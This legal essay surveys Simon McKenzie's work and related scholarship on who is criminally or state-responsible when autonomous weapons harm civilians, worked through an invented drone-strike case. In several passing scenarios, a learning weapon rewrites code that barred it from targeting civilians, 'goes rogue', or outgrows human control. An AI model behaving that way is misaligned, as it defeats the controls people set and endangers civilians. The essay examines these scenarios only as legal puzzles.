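# Simon McKenzie on State Responsibility and Accountability for Autonomous and AI-Enabled Weapons

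## McKenzie's work and the two kinds of legal responsibility

Simon McKenzie is an Australian legal scholar who writes on international criminal law and the law of armed conflict, particularly how they apply when armed forces use autonomous systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without a person intervening at that moment. It belongs to a wider class of AI-enabled capabilities that also includes cyber tools and software that suggests targets to a human. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives Russia's Lancet and Israel's Harpy as examples of autonomous weapons, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel as examples of systems that sort people and objects from data.

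International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. It is less clear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits civilians anyway. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Dan Kuwali, a brigadier general and former commandant of Malawi's National Defence College, reviews these discussions in an undated essay, *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*. He writes that the resulting guiding principles reflect wide but not unanimous agreement that existing humanitarian law applies and that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Responsibility must then rest with people and states, and international law has separate rules for each.

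### McKenzie's career and writings

McKenzie came to the subject from criminal law. According to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Simon McKenzie*, he earned his doctorate in international criminal law at the University of Melbourne in 2018. Before joining Queensland, he worked at the International Criminal Court as a researcher assisting the prosecutor's special adviser on humanitarian law. His 2020 book is about Israeli settlements and the court. At Queensland he was a research fellow in Law and the Future of War, a group that studies new military technology.

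He has since moved to Griffith University, also in Queensland, where he is a senior lecturer in the law school. The older profile still lists him as a Queensland research fellow, but ARDC's *ORCID Profile*, an entry in an Australian research database, lists Griffith as his current organisation. CivicGraph's record of his latest grant, *The laws of war and the use of decision support systems* (2026), also places him at Griffith, leading a project, due to run to the end of 2028, on how targeting software has shaped the laws of war.

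The Queensland research on autonomous systems had Australian defence funding. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced a five-year, $9 million study with the University of New South Wales in Canberra, supported by the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems. Rain Liivoja, the Queensland law professor who co-led the study and has written several pieces with McKenzie, said at the time that autonomous systems may be more reliable than human decision-makers in some high-risk circumstances. The University of Queensland's *Professor Rain Liivoja* dates the funding from 2019 to 2024. The 2019 announcement does not name McKenzie, though he contributed to the research centre's blog in 2020. These connections are relevant to weighing the group's work, though they do not count against a legal argument.

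The first of McKenzie's writings to bear on accountability is a 2019 conference paper with Eve Massingham, a Queensland colleague, on whether a weapons review, a state's legal assessment of a new weapon, affects criminal liability. Their chapter "Testing knowledge" followed in 2021 or 2022 (the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* gives the earlier year, the profile the later). Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja wrote a short piece on command in 2020 and a full article on it in 2022, with Liivoja as first author of the article. Two 2021 articles deal with cyber operations: McKenzie's own on attacks against civilian data, and one with Massingham on the precautions a defender must take. Several pieces from 2020 onwards concern uncrewed vessels. "The computer did it, not me!", a 2025 chapter by Samuli Haataja and McKenzie, discusses allocating international responsibility for autonomous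 cyber capabilities. A July 2026 conference paper with Liivoja concerns decision support in targeting.

Most of this work is about criminal law, command, cyber operations or uncrewed vessels. One chapter, published in 2025, directly addresses how international responsibility is allocated. Haataja is its first author and had already written on his own about when a state is responsible for what an autonomous cyber tool does, so the chapter's arguments are his as well as McKenzie's.

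Two other pieces come close to the question without addressing it. According to the abstract reproduced by ARDC, McKenzie and Massingham's 2023 article on AUKUS, the security arrangement between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, explores when a state might be complicit in a partner's international wrongs. In *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons but no crew*, published in The Conversation, McKenzie discussed the rule that a warship must have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. On a plain reading, a vessel with nobody on board does not meet this requirement. McKenzie argued that the rule dates from the nineteenth century, when states wanted to distinguish their warships from privateers, and that its purpose is to keep the ship under a state's control. This argument concerns a vessel's legal status and right to fight, and does not settle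 who is responsible for an unlawful strike.

### Prosecuting a person, or holding a state responsible

Individual criminal responsibility is a person's liability for an international crime. The accused might be the commander who ordered an attack, the operator who launched the weapon or, less typically, an official or engineer involved at an earlier stage. The trial can take place in a national court, a court martial or the International Criminal Court, which was created by the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court may take a case only where no state with jurisdiction is genuinely dealing with it, and it can try people but not states or companies.

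The prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a crime within the court's jurisdiction took place, that the accused took part in it in a way the law recognises (for example by ordering it, assisting it or, as a commander, failing to prevent it), and that the accused had the state of mind required for the crime and the form of participation. The court normally imprisons those it convicts and can also order them to pay reparations to victims. Punishment is nonetheless central to the process. In *Mercy and International Criminal Justice*, McKenzie (2025) writes that the purpose of international criminal law is "holding those responsible accountable through punishment".

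State responsibility is the set of rules on when a state has committed an internationally wrongful act and what it then owes. The standard text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, which binds states without one. Under Article 2 a state commits a wrongful act when two conditions hold:

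- attribution: the conduct, an action or an omission, counts in law as the conduct of that state;
- breach: the conduct does not conform to an international obligation of that state.

Attribution in this sense is a legal step, separate from the technical work of finding out who carried out an attack, although a cyber case may require that work first.

A claim of state responsibility is made against a state, not an individual, and does not generally require proof that anyone meant harm. Whether intention or carelessness matters depends on the particular obligation. The claimant is usually another state, which can raise the matter through diplomacy, agree to arbitration, or go to the International Court of Justice if both states have accepted that court's jurisdiction. In some circumstances individuals can bring a state before a human rights court. A state that loses must end any continuing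 wrongful conduct and make reparation for the injury.

A single event can fall under both sets of rules. Article 25 of the Rome Statute provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states, and Article 58 of the Articles on State Responsibility leaves open the responsibility of individuals. The 1995 massacre at Srebrenica led to rulings on both. In 2004 the appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found General Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb commander, guilty of aiding and abetting genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice decided Bosnia's claim against Serbia, holding that the killings were not attributable to Serbia but that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide. Neither ruling determined the other, because the first concerned what a general knew and did and the second concerned a state's obligations.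 By the same logic, a state can still be responsible when a commander is acquitted, and paying compensation does not remove the commander's individual responsibility.

### The accountability gap

The accountability gap is the claim that autonomous weapons can cause serious violations for which the law can hold no one to account. Kuwali is a current proponent, at least of the view that the risk is serious. Proponents argue that programmers, designers, commanders and operators are all removed, sometimes far removed, from the moment when the weapon picks its target. The weapon's behaviour in a real environment may also be unpredictable, and how it reached its decision may be opaque. Together, they argue, these factors make it very hard to trace the decision back to a person. Kuwali also reports the reply from defenders of the weapons, which is that people still design, program, activate and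 deploy them, and that each of those choices can be a basis for responsibility.

Kuwali argues from features of the technology and cites no prosecution or claim that failed because of them. He also uses "accountability vacuum" to make two claims that need different evidence. In one place the phrase means that the frameworks of individual and state responsibility both fail, and in another it means only that no human is criminally liable.

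In one version of the problem, civilians die in an attack that the law forbids, yet no person meets the conditions for a war crime. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, calls this the "responsibility gap" and distinguishes it from the difficulty of identifying who carried out a cyber operation. Better forensic work may identify an unknown hacker, but it will not help if investigators already know everyone involved and none of them had the state of mind that the crime requires. Kuwali is mostly worried about the responsibility gap. He argues that if a weapon's decisions are unpredictable, it may be hard to show intent, knowledge or even negligence in the people who sent it.

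To say that no state is responsible is a much bigger claim, because it requires that either attribution or breach fail for each state involved in the attack. Kuwali instead thinks the deploying state "arguably remains responsible" when its armed forces act through a machine, and adds that a state may also be responsible for failing to prevent or control unlawful use. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* starts from the observation that autonomy and unpredictability typically make accountability difficult, which is a weaker claim than that no state would be responsible.

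*No remedy for victims.* Here somebody may well be legally guilty or responsible, but the injured and the bereaved get nothing because no court has jurisdiction, the evidence stays secret, or nobody pays. In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch urged states to set up accessible mechanisms for remedy and redress for military AI. It also asked them to acknowledge new difficulties for accountability, which it attributed to the design of the systems, the way armed forces license and contract for them, and the role of private companies. The briefing covers software that supports human decisions and expressly excludes autonomous weapons. Its points about secrecy and contractors plausibly apply to those weapons too, but its points about human judgment apply less well, since with decision support a person still chooses the target.

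Any one of these can be true while the others are false. A state might compensate every family without a court convicting anyone, or a commander might go to prison while the families receive no compensation. Evidence that criminal law will struggle with autonomous weapons therefore does not by itself show that nobody will be held responsible for them.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it gives the two sets of rules the same facts to work on.

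In an armed conflict, a state's armed forces use an autonomous drone that selects and attacks vehicles without a person intervening at that moment. Before the drone entered service, the state's weapons review recorded that it misidentified civilian vehicles in 3 of 100 trials in clear air and 20 of 100 in dust. The commander who later uses the drone receives only the figure for clear air and orders an attack in dust. The drone strikes a civilian bus.

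## Individual criminal responsibility and the role of weapons reviews

To convict the commander in the bus case of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew or intended. In *Testing knowledge*, Massingham and McKenzie (2021) propose using weapons review documents as evidence of this. They thus link the review, which states have a duty to conduct, to the trial of an individual at the International Criminal Court. They also published a summary of the chapter, *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*.

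### The argument of "Testing knowledge"

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, so the general rules of humanitarian and criminal law apply to them. Massingham and McKenzie infer that deploying a weapon with some autonomous functions is not automatically a breach of humanitarian law, much less a war crime. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on the system's features, its technical capabilities and the circumstances. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians limits where and when armed forces may use these weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

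They argue that responsibility stays with people. Military personnel choose to use a weapon because they find it operationally useful, and the law does not let them transfer responsibility for that choice to a machine. It matters whether humans can use the weapon lawfully, not whether the weapon can "apply" the law itself. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, agrees that a machine cannot be the defendant, since it cannot form intent and punishment would mean nothing to it.

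Massingham and McKenzie add that humanitarian and criminal law both focus on the conduct of humans, not of states. This is right for criminal law but too narrow for humanitarian law, because its treaties bind states and the duty to review weapons falls on states. Their argument is about criminal trials and does not rule out state responsibility.

The difficulty is the mental element. In general, the Rome Statute requires that the accused either meant the prohibited result to happen or knew that it was virtually certain. Recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough. Massingham and McKenzie give two examples, a weapon that has "gone rogue" and one that learns for itself and rewrites the code that barred it from targeting civilians. The operator may not have been virtually certain that the weapon would attack these people, or that they were civilians. If so, perhaps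 nobody is guilty. A weapon that rewrites its own prohibitions is an extreme example, but an ordinary classification error, like the one in the bus case, raises the same problem.

### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

Article 30 sets the default mental element for crimes before the court. Unless another provision says otherwise, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge, which the article defines separately for each part of a crime:

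- for conduct, the person means to engage in it;
- for a consequence, the person means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events";
- for a circumstance, such as the civilian status of a victim, the person is aware that it exists.

The judges read the words "will occur" to mean "virtual certainty". Zamani notes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that, in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court declined to extend liability to someone who merely foresees a harmful outcome and accepts the risk.

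The most likely charge in the bus case is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The commander plainly meant to launch an attack. The prosecutor would also have to show that the commander meant it to strike civilians, or knew that it would.

Massingham and McKenzie call this high threshold a policy decision by the drafters, who limited guilt to people who "directly or obliquely intended the unlawful outcome". Oblique intention covers someone who does not want a result but knows it is virtually certain. Coco also describes the threshold as deliberately high. If that is right, the gap exists because states chose to leave some careless killing outside the court's reach, whatever the weapon, and they could amend the treaty. Coco is open to lower thresholds, possibly including negligence by those who design or deploy AI. Massingham and McKenzie's proposal keeps the current threshold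 and aims to improve the evidence. They also stress that a person who deliberately designs or uses an autonomous weapon to attack civilians still commits a crime under the Statute.

### What a weapons review should record

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022), which Marta Bo and two colleagues wrote for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats the duty as binding only on parties to the protocol, because it has not become customary law. A state's failure to carry out a review can be a wrongful act, but in a criminal trial the review is valuable for its records.

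Massingham and McKenzie say a review of a conventional weapon should produce information on its range, effects and failure rate. For an autonomous weapon, they would add what data was used to program or train it, how predictable it is and whether it shows signs of learning for itself. Predictability needs to be covered separately because, as SIPRI explains, it differs from reliability, and a system that rarely fails may still fail in very unpredictable ways.

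Not everyone who deploys a weapon will see all of this. Massingham and McKenzie would let the detail given to each level of the military hierarchy vary with the nature of the weapon, the level of risk and the intended use. They want armed forces to document how they distribute the information and to make that record available to investigators if the need arises. A prosecutor could then reason in four steps:

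1. The reviewers found a particular weakness in the weapon.
2. The distribution record shows that the finding reached the commander before the attack.
3. The commander therefore probably knew of the weakness when giving the order.
4. That knowledge does or does not meet the mental element of the crime.

The third step can be challenged because a commander may receive a report without reading or understanding it. The defence can also use the same record. Massingham and McKenzie say that a review may provide evidence that the user acted consistently with humanitarian law, "or vice versa". A commander who received good results for the conditions of the attack would have documentary evidence of honestly believing that the weapon would work.

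Awkwardly, this means the commanders who are told least are the hardest to convict. Recording who received what information helps to some extent, because investigators can also see who had the missing information and did not pass it on.

Reviews have weaknesses that would also matter at a trial. SIPRI finds few, if any, internationally agreed standards for how to conduct one. Self-learning systems probably need repeated or even continuous review, and states have not settled which changes should trigger a new one, so a figure from an earlier review may be out of date by the day of the attack. McKenzie co-produces the podcast Law and the Future of War, whose episode *Legal review of autonomous weapons* covers whether a single review is enough for a self-learning device and whether states can trust reviews by the developers. Bo adds in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable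 Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how the same model will perform in new circumstances. Either side at a trial could use that point to challenge a rate that hurts its case.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, and the Rome Statute lets a state resist disclosures it believes would harm its national security. A government whose officer is on trial could release the records that clear the officer and withhold the rest. National prosecutors and courts martial could probably obtain the documents more easily, so the proposal may work better in domestic trials than at the International Criminal Court.

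### The bus case with the missing figure

On the original facts, the distribution record favours the commander because it shows that they had seen only the low error rate for clear air. A prosecutor could argue that anyone ordering an attack in dust should have asked for the error rate in dust. But that is an accusation of negligence, which Article 30 does not cover.

If the commander had also received the figure of 20 in 100, the prosecutor could prove that the commander knew of a serious risk to civilians and went ahead anyway. The evidence would be much stronger, but awareness of a one-in-five chance would still fall short of virtual certainty that the result "will occur". The drone did not make the mistake in the other 80 trials, so a commander relying on the review would have expected it to recognise the bus.

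The chance of a mistake rises with the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets. If each encounter carries an independent 20 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error in *n* encounters is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 89 per cent for ten vehicles and 99 per cent for twenty. A commander who knowingly sent the drone over a busy road in dust might be close to certain that it would misidentify some civilian vehicle, though not this particular bus. It is unclear whether a court would accept this near-certainty as enough. The independence assumption is doubtful, because the same dust affects every encounter.

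A review could support a conviction more directly if it recorded a consistent failure, for example that in dust the drone classified every bus as a military truck. Coco reports a similar argument about an AI system trained in one environment and deployed in another where it predictably fails. But most test results will probably be closer to 20 failures in 100, and these prove risk-taking rather than intent.

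### Recklessness outside the Rome Statute

Massingham and McKenzie at one point refer to the absence of "international criminal liability for recklessness". This describes the general rule at the International Criminal Court but is too broad for international law as a whole. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" where death or serious injury results. Under the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, "wilfully" includes recklessness, and, as Coco notes, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. Heller (2023), who defends autonomous weapons, also accepts that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law.

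One of Coco's scenarios resembles the bus case. A general knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for combatants, dismisses the concern under pressure for results, and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. Coco concludes that the general could be guilty as a principal perpetrator if the recklessness standard applied. By the same reasoning, a commander who had seen the 20 in 100 figure would be at real risk of conviction. The evidence that Massingham and McKenzie want to preserve may therefore be most useful outside the court they designed their argument for.

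This route also has limits. The Yugoslav tribunal has closed, so the trial would probably take place in a national court, where the result would depend on the standard in that country's law. The prosecutor would still have to show that the commander actually foresaw the risk, which would be hard if the commander received only the clear-air figure. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an article by Bo, reports that even the lower, risk-based standards would not be met in most scenarios. Bo argues that this is because autonomy in targeting changes the conditions in which people perceive and judge the risks.

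The definition of the crime is also a problem. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon that is programmed to hit a tank but hits a bus full of civilians. This is most naturally described as an indiscriminate attack, one that fails to distinguish civilians from military targets, but neither the protocol nor the Rome Statute defines such an attack as a separate war crime. International judges have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. Bo considers the fit awkward, because an indiscriminate attack involves a lack of targeting, while an attack on civilians involves an intention to target them.

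Bo also asks what happens if an operator supervising the weapon fails to stop it. The protocol requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no equivalent general clause, and its drafters deleted a provision on omissions. Scholars disagree about what follows from this.

### Superiors, programmers and reviewers

Command responsibility under Article 28 has a less demanding mental element than Article 30. A military commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander "should have known" about and failed to prevent or punish. Coco doubts that a weapon can be a subordinate or commit a crime, but a superior could still be liable if a human subordinate used the drone criminally. If the commander in the bus case committed no crime, that commander's own superior is not liable under this doctrine.

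The officer who failed to pass on the dust figure poses a similar problem. Assisting a crime generally requires that somebody commit one, and the Rome Statute also requires the assistant to act for the purpose of facilitating it, though other tribunals have accepted knowledge instead of purpose. If the officer hid the figure so that the drone would kill civilians, a court might treat the officer as a perpetrator acting through an innocent commander. The International Criminal Court would not convict an officer who was merely careless.

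Programmers are further from the attack. Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or ‘out of’ control?*, starts with the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while running Uber's automated driving technology. Prosecutors dropped the investigation into Uber in March 2019 and charged the person in the driver's seat in 2020, after safety investigators had reported failings by both in November 2019. Bo argues that programmers can be held responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee and that fell within their duties. A faulty algorithm might meet this test, but wrong labels from an outside data company arguably would not, because the programmer could not foresee them.

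That test addresses whether the programmer caused the harm, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element. Coco points out that developers may finish their work months or years before an attack, which makes it hard to show that they shared a criminal plan with the people who used the weapon. A review that recorded the training data and known faults could at least show what the programmers had disclosed. Bo also raises the unresolved question of whether the weapons reviewers themselves could be liable.

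Zamani discusses another kind of record, the "advance control directive", which documents a commander's legal and operational intentions before deployment. Together with the weapons review, it would show what the commander knew and was trying to do. Zamani cautions that a machine-learning system may not interpret such directives reliably.

### Whether the gap is special to machines

Heller, an international lawyer who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, argues that a gap in accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank, does not commit a war crime. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If machines eventually make fewer of these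 errors, using them could result in fewer deaths for which nobody is guilty.

Bo replies that an existing gap is no reason to accept another as inevitable. She also doubts that the two can be compared cleanly, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and because people and machines work together in practice, each contributing to the other's mistakes. Studies of some aviation accidents suggest that blame stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo fears that courts will either blame operators in the same way or spread responsibility so thinly that nobody is held responsible. She acknowledges that this is a prediction, since nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system.

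Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. He says that psychological research and firing statistics give some evidence about human error, and that states should have to show that their weapons comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He concedes that weapons may never meet this standard in some settings, such as close fighting in dense cities. This does not directly answer Bo's argument about accountability.

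Heller has the stronger argument on the narrower point. A pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a military truck in the dust would not be convicted under the Rome Statute either. But his comparison is about whether to prohibit the weapons, and fewer errors overall would not help a prosecutor in the case of this bus. Weapons reviews complicate the comparison further, because the drone's reviewers recorded how often it mistakes buses for trucks in dust, while probably nobody measured this for the pilot in advance. Where recklessness is enough for guilt and the commander was told the error rate, the drone's mistake could be easier to prosecute than the pilot's.

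## Command, and when a machine's conduct is the state's conduct

The commander in the bus case would probably not be convicted under the Rome Statute, but a claim against the state would still be possible. That claim begins with attribution, the legal step of treating the strike as the state's own conduct. Attribution depends on who acted and in what capacity, not on what the commander knew about the drone's errors in dust.

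### The rules of attribution

A state can act only through people, so the Articles on State Responsibility set out whose conduct counts as the state's. Four of them matter most for weapons:

- Article 4 covers the state's organs, from ministries and courts to individual soldiers, including anyone to whom national law gives that status.
- Article 5 covers people and bodies that are not organs but that national law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a company running a prison, while they are exercising it.
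- Article 7 keeps the conduct of both groups attributable when they exceed their authority or disobey orders, provided they were acting in their official capacity.
- Article 8 covers private people or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

Attribution is easiest for regular armed forces. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, treats AI-aided attacks by the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian militaries as attributable under Article 4 because those forces are undoubtedly state organs. Under humanitarian law, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, explains that some commentators think Article 91 covers even what soldiers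 do in a private capacity, which Article 7 does not. They reason that soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to face situations where it is unclear whether they are acting for the state.

The commander in the bus case is a soldier who gave the order as part of the job, so the order is the state's act. Under Article 7, it would still be the state's act if superiors had banned using the drone in dusty weather and the commander had ignored them. If a private contractor had launched the drone, the claimant would need to show either that the law gave the contractor public authority or that the state had instructed, directed or controlled the operation.

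Conduct is harder to attribute to a state when an armed group carries it out, as would happen if the state had given the drone to rebels fighting in another country. Courts have read the control requirement in Article 8 in two ways. In Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the operation in which the violations occurred. In the 1999 case of Duško Tadić, the Yugoslav tribunal held that overall control was enough, meaning that the state had a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions. Merely supplying the drone would satisfy neither test. Zigane prefers overall control where AI is involved, because opaque algorithms and weaker chains of decision make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. This is a good practical point, but the International Court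 of Justice rejected the overall control test for state responsibility in its 2007 Bosnia judgment, so a claimant there would have to prove effective control.

If the recipient were another state, Article 16 could make the supplier responsible for knowingly assisting a wrongful act. Zigane thinks American aid to Israel appears to meet the conditions. The supplier would be responsible for its own assistance, but the attack would still be attributed to the state that carried it out.

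### Why machines are awkward for these rules

Lawyers usually understand organs and entities as people or bodies made up of people, and a drone is neither. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin concludes from the International Law Commission's commentary that state responsibility requires human conduct. In the bus case, the commander decided to attack vehicles in a certain area, but the drone selected the bus. If the relevant conduct is selecting the bus, nobody covered by the Articles seems to have done it.

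The same problem arises with software. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, cite Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that had infiltrated an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get into the plant's systems, but could then manipulate data there without real-time instructions from its creators. They argue that Stuxnet was the first highly autonomous weapon, under some definitions of a weapon.

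"The computer did it, not me!" is a 2025 chapter by Haataja and McKenzie on responsibility for AI-enabled autonomous cyber capabilities. It is on pages 226 to 249 of *International Law and Technological Change*, according to the University of Queensland's publication list. Irène Couzigou edited the book, published by Edward Elgar. It appeared in December 2025 and grew out of a June 2022 conference in Aberdeen, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Professor Couzigou edited a book 'International Law and Technological Change'*. The chapter is in the part on technology and international accountability, according to the bookseller Wildy's contents list.

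Haataja has also written about these questions alone, in a chapter on attribution in Liivoja and Väljataga's book and in a 2024 paper for the Australian Army. McKenzie's co-authorship of the later chapter is not evidence that he shares the views in those two works.

### The weapon as a tool

Most of these writers say that the weapon is a tool, and that the state is responsible because its people decided to use it. They disagree about why that decision is enough to make the state responsible.

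Boutin argues that attribution relies on a causal link between what a human did and the breach of international law, so it depends on finding the human decision that had a real influence on the outcome. If an operator uses image recognition as a visual aid while watching the scene directly, the operator's conduct is enough for attribution. With an air defence system in automatic mode, the operator may have an override but too little time or information to use it well, so Boutin relies on the conduct of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. Targeting software that makes recommendations falls between these two cases. If the operator cannot genuinely assess the recommendations, the conduct of the officials who adopted the software is a better basis for attribution.

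The bus drone works autonomously once launched, like the air defence system. The commander ordered the attack, and other officials approved the drone for service despite the trial results in dust. All of them are organs of the state. Even if the commander's contribution looks small because the commander didn't have the figure, Boutin's approach can rely on the conduct of the officials who did.

Gaeta thinks the search for a cause is a mistake. Roberto Ago, the Commission's rapporteur whose reports shaped the attribution rules, called attribution a "normative" operation that had nothing to do with natural causality, and the Commission took the same position in its commentary. On this view a soldier's act is the state's because the soldier is performing a function of the state, whether or not the soldier caused a breach. An attack by the armed forces is therefore an act of the state whatever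 weapon they use, even if it malfunctions. Causation may still matter at the next stage if the obligation requires it.

Gaeta's account fits the Articles better. Boutin's test raises the question of how much influence is enough, and Gaeta points out that Boutin already accepts fairly remote decisions, such as the decision to adopt a system. If those count, it is hard to see why launching a more autonomous weapon would not. Gaeta also fears that a causal test would let a government blame an unlawful strike on software nobody can explain and deny that the strike was its act.

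Both approaches attribute the bus strike to the state. They differ only over a future system, perhaps even a sentient one, that is so independent that Boutin thinks its link to human conduct could be too weak for attribution. Boutin suggests that such a system might count as an agent under the state's direction or control, but calls this problematic because it implies that the machine is an independent subject. Gaeta describes the scenario as covering any intelligent weapon that its operator cannot stop, which is broader than what Boutin wrote. Overall, Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

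Gaeta also finds the suggestion technically flawed because Article 7, on conduct that exceeds instructions, does not extend to agents who fall only under Article 8. If the drone were such an agent and had been instructed to attack military vehicles, the state could argue that hitting a bus fell outside its instructions. The Article 8 route is therefore least reliable for malfunctions, even though those cases need it most.

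*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja 2024) examines these capabilities under the rules on force, self-defence, intervention and sovereignty. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's summary, the core legal issues are the same as for cyber operations generally, although autonomy makes them more complex and AI makes unintended effects more likely. In one example from the Australian government, in DFAT's *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, one state's defence department disables another's tax office and corporate regulator. Establishing that the department did it would be the hard part in practice, but once investigators had done so, Article 4 would cover the operation whether or not the software chose some of its own targets.

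The tool view is easiest to apply to software that recommends targets, because a person still approves each strike. Wiese and Langer, in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), apply it to Lavender, the Israeli system that flagged suspected militants. They rely on press interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system flagged up to 37,000 people and that staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. Wiese and Langer find relevant human decisions in the choice of training data, the commanders' sweeping approval of the lists and the final check. The person making that check acts as an organ of the state even when careless, so haste does not weaken attribution.

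### The machine as an organ of the state

The legal scholar Jaemin Lee considers that AI systems may outgrow human control, making it problematic to hold their creators or owners responsible. Rohit Gupta reports in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that Lee suggests the words "organ" and "entity" in the Articles could cover an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Gaeta discusses a similar, earlier proposal in cyber law, made in 2013, to recognise autonomous software as a state agent and require signatures or watermarks in its code to show whether it was civil or military.

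The drone's choice of the bus would then itself be the state's conduct, with no need to rely on the commander's order. Article 7 would also apply, so the state could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the drone had exceeded its instructions.

According to Gupta, Pacholska and Haataja support Lee's solution because nothing prohibits it and it serves a useful purpose. Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) examines military AI from the perspective of state responsibility and, by Gupta's account, accepts that Lee's reading is a proposal for what the law should become. Haataja presumably expresses his support in his 2021 chapter.

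Gupta objects that the absence of a prohibition is not a legal basis. The Articles use words like "organ" and "entity" to identify the human beings behind an act, and a state's freedom to define its organs in national law does not obviously extend to machines. This seems right as a statement of existing law. The proposal might cause trouble if lawyers came to see it as necessary, because a state that had never made its drone an organ could then try to argue that the drone's conduct was not the state's.

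For fully autonomous systems, Gupta would rely on duties to prevent harm. States must not knowingly let their territory be used against the rights of other states, and must protect people from human rights violations by private persons. By extension, a state might have to prevent harm by a rogue AI system, and the conduct attributed to the state would be its officials' failure to prevent that harm. Gupta admits that these are duties of due diligence, so a state could reply that it did its best or could not foresee what an opaque system would do.

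In the bus case that reply would be weak, because the reviewers had recorded the problem with dust. But a claimant would have no reason to take this route when the order to attack is already attributable to the state. Gupta agrees that the current rules are enough for current systems. He is less accurate about Boutin. He says Boutin absolves the state in the most speculative scenario, but Boutin offers Article 8 as a possible answer.

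### Whose conduct humanitarian law governs

Massingham and McKenzie remark that humanitarian and criminal law focus on the conduct of humans and not of states. This partly supports the tool view, because that view treats the human choice to use a weapon as the conduct attributed to the state.

Taken literally, though, the remark would leave the state out. Gaeta stresses that the rules on prohibited attacks bind the parties to a conflict directly, whatever weapon they use. She contrasts them with the duty to rescue people at sea, under which a state must require the master of a ship to help. If a ship has no master on board, it is debatable whether that duty applies. The ban on attacking civilians doesn't raise this doubt, because the state itself must comply with it.

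The two positions are consistent if the remark is about who carries out legal obligations rather than who owes them. A commander's order can then be evidence against the commander in a criminal trial and, separately, an act of the state. Massingham and McKenzie do not make this second point.

### Command over autonomous craft

Some rules of armed conflict depend on a particular person being in charge. In *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, a 2020 post on the blog Opinio Juris, Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja examine the requirement that warships and military aircraft be under military command. Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be commanded by a commissioned officer. For military aircraft, the requirement comes from customary law, as recorded in the 1923 Hague Rules of Aerial Warfare, and the commander can be any member of the armed forces.

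They argue that command can help ensure accountability. They quote a Canadian general, Ray Crabbe, as saying that command includes responsibility for the orders a commander does and does not issue. Command also justifies the craft's right to take part in hostilities, which a state "cannot – and must not –" outsource.

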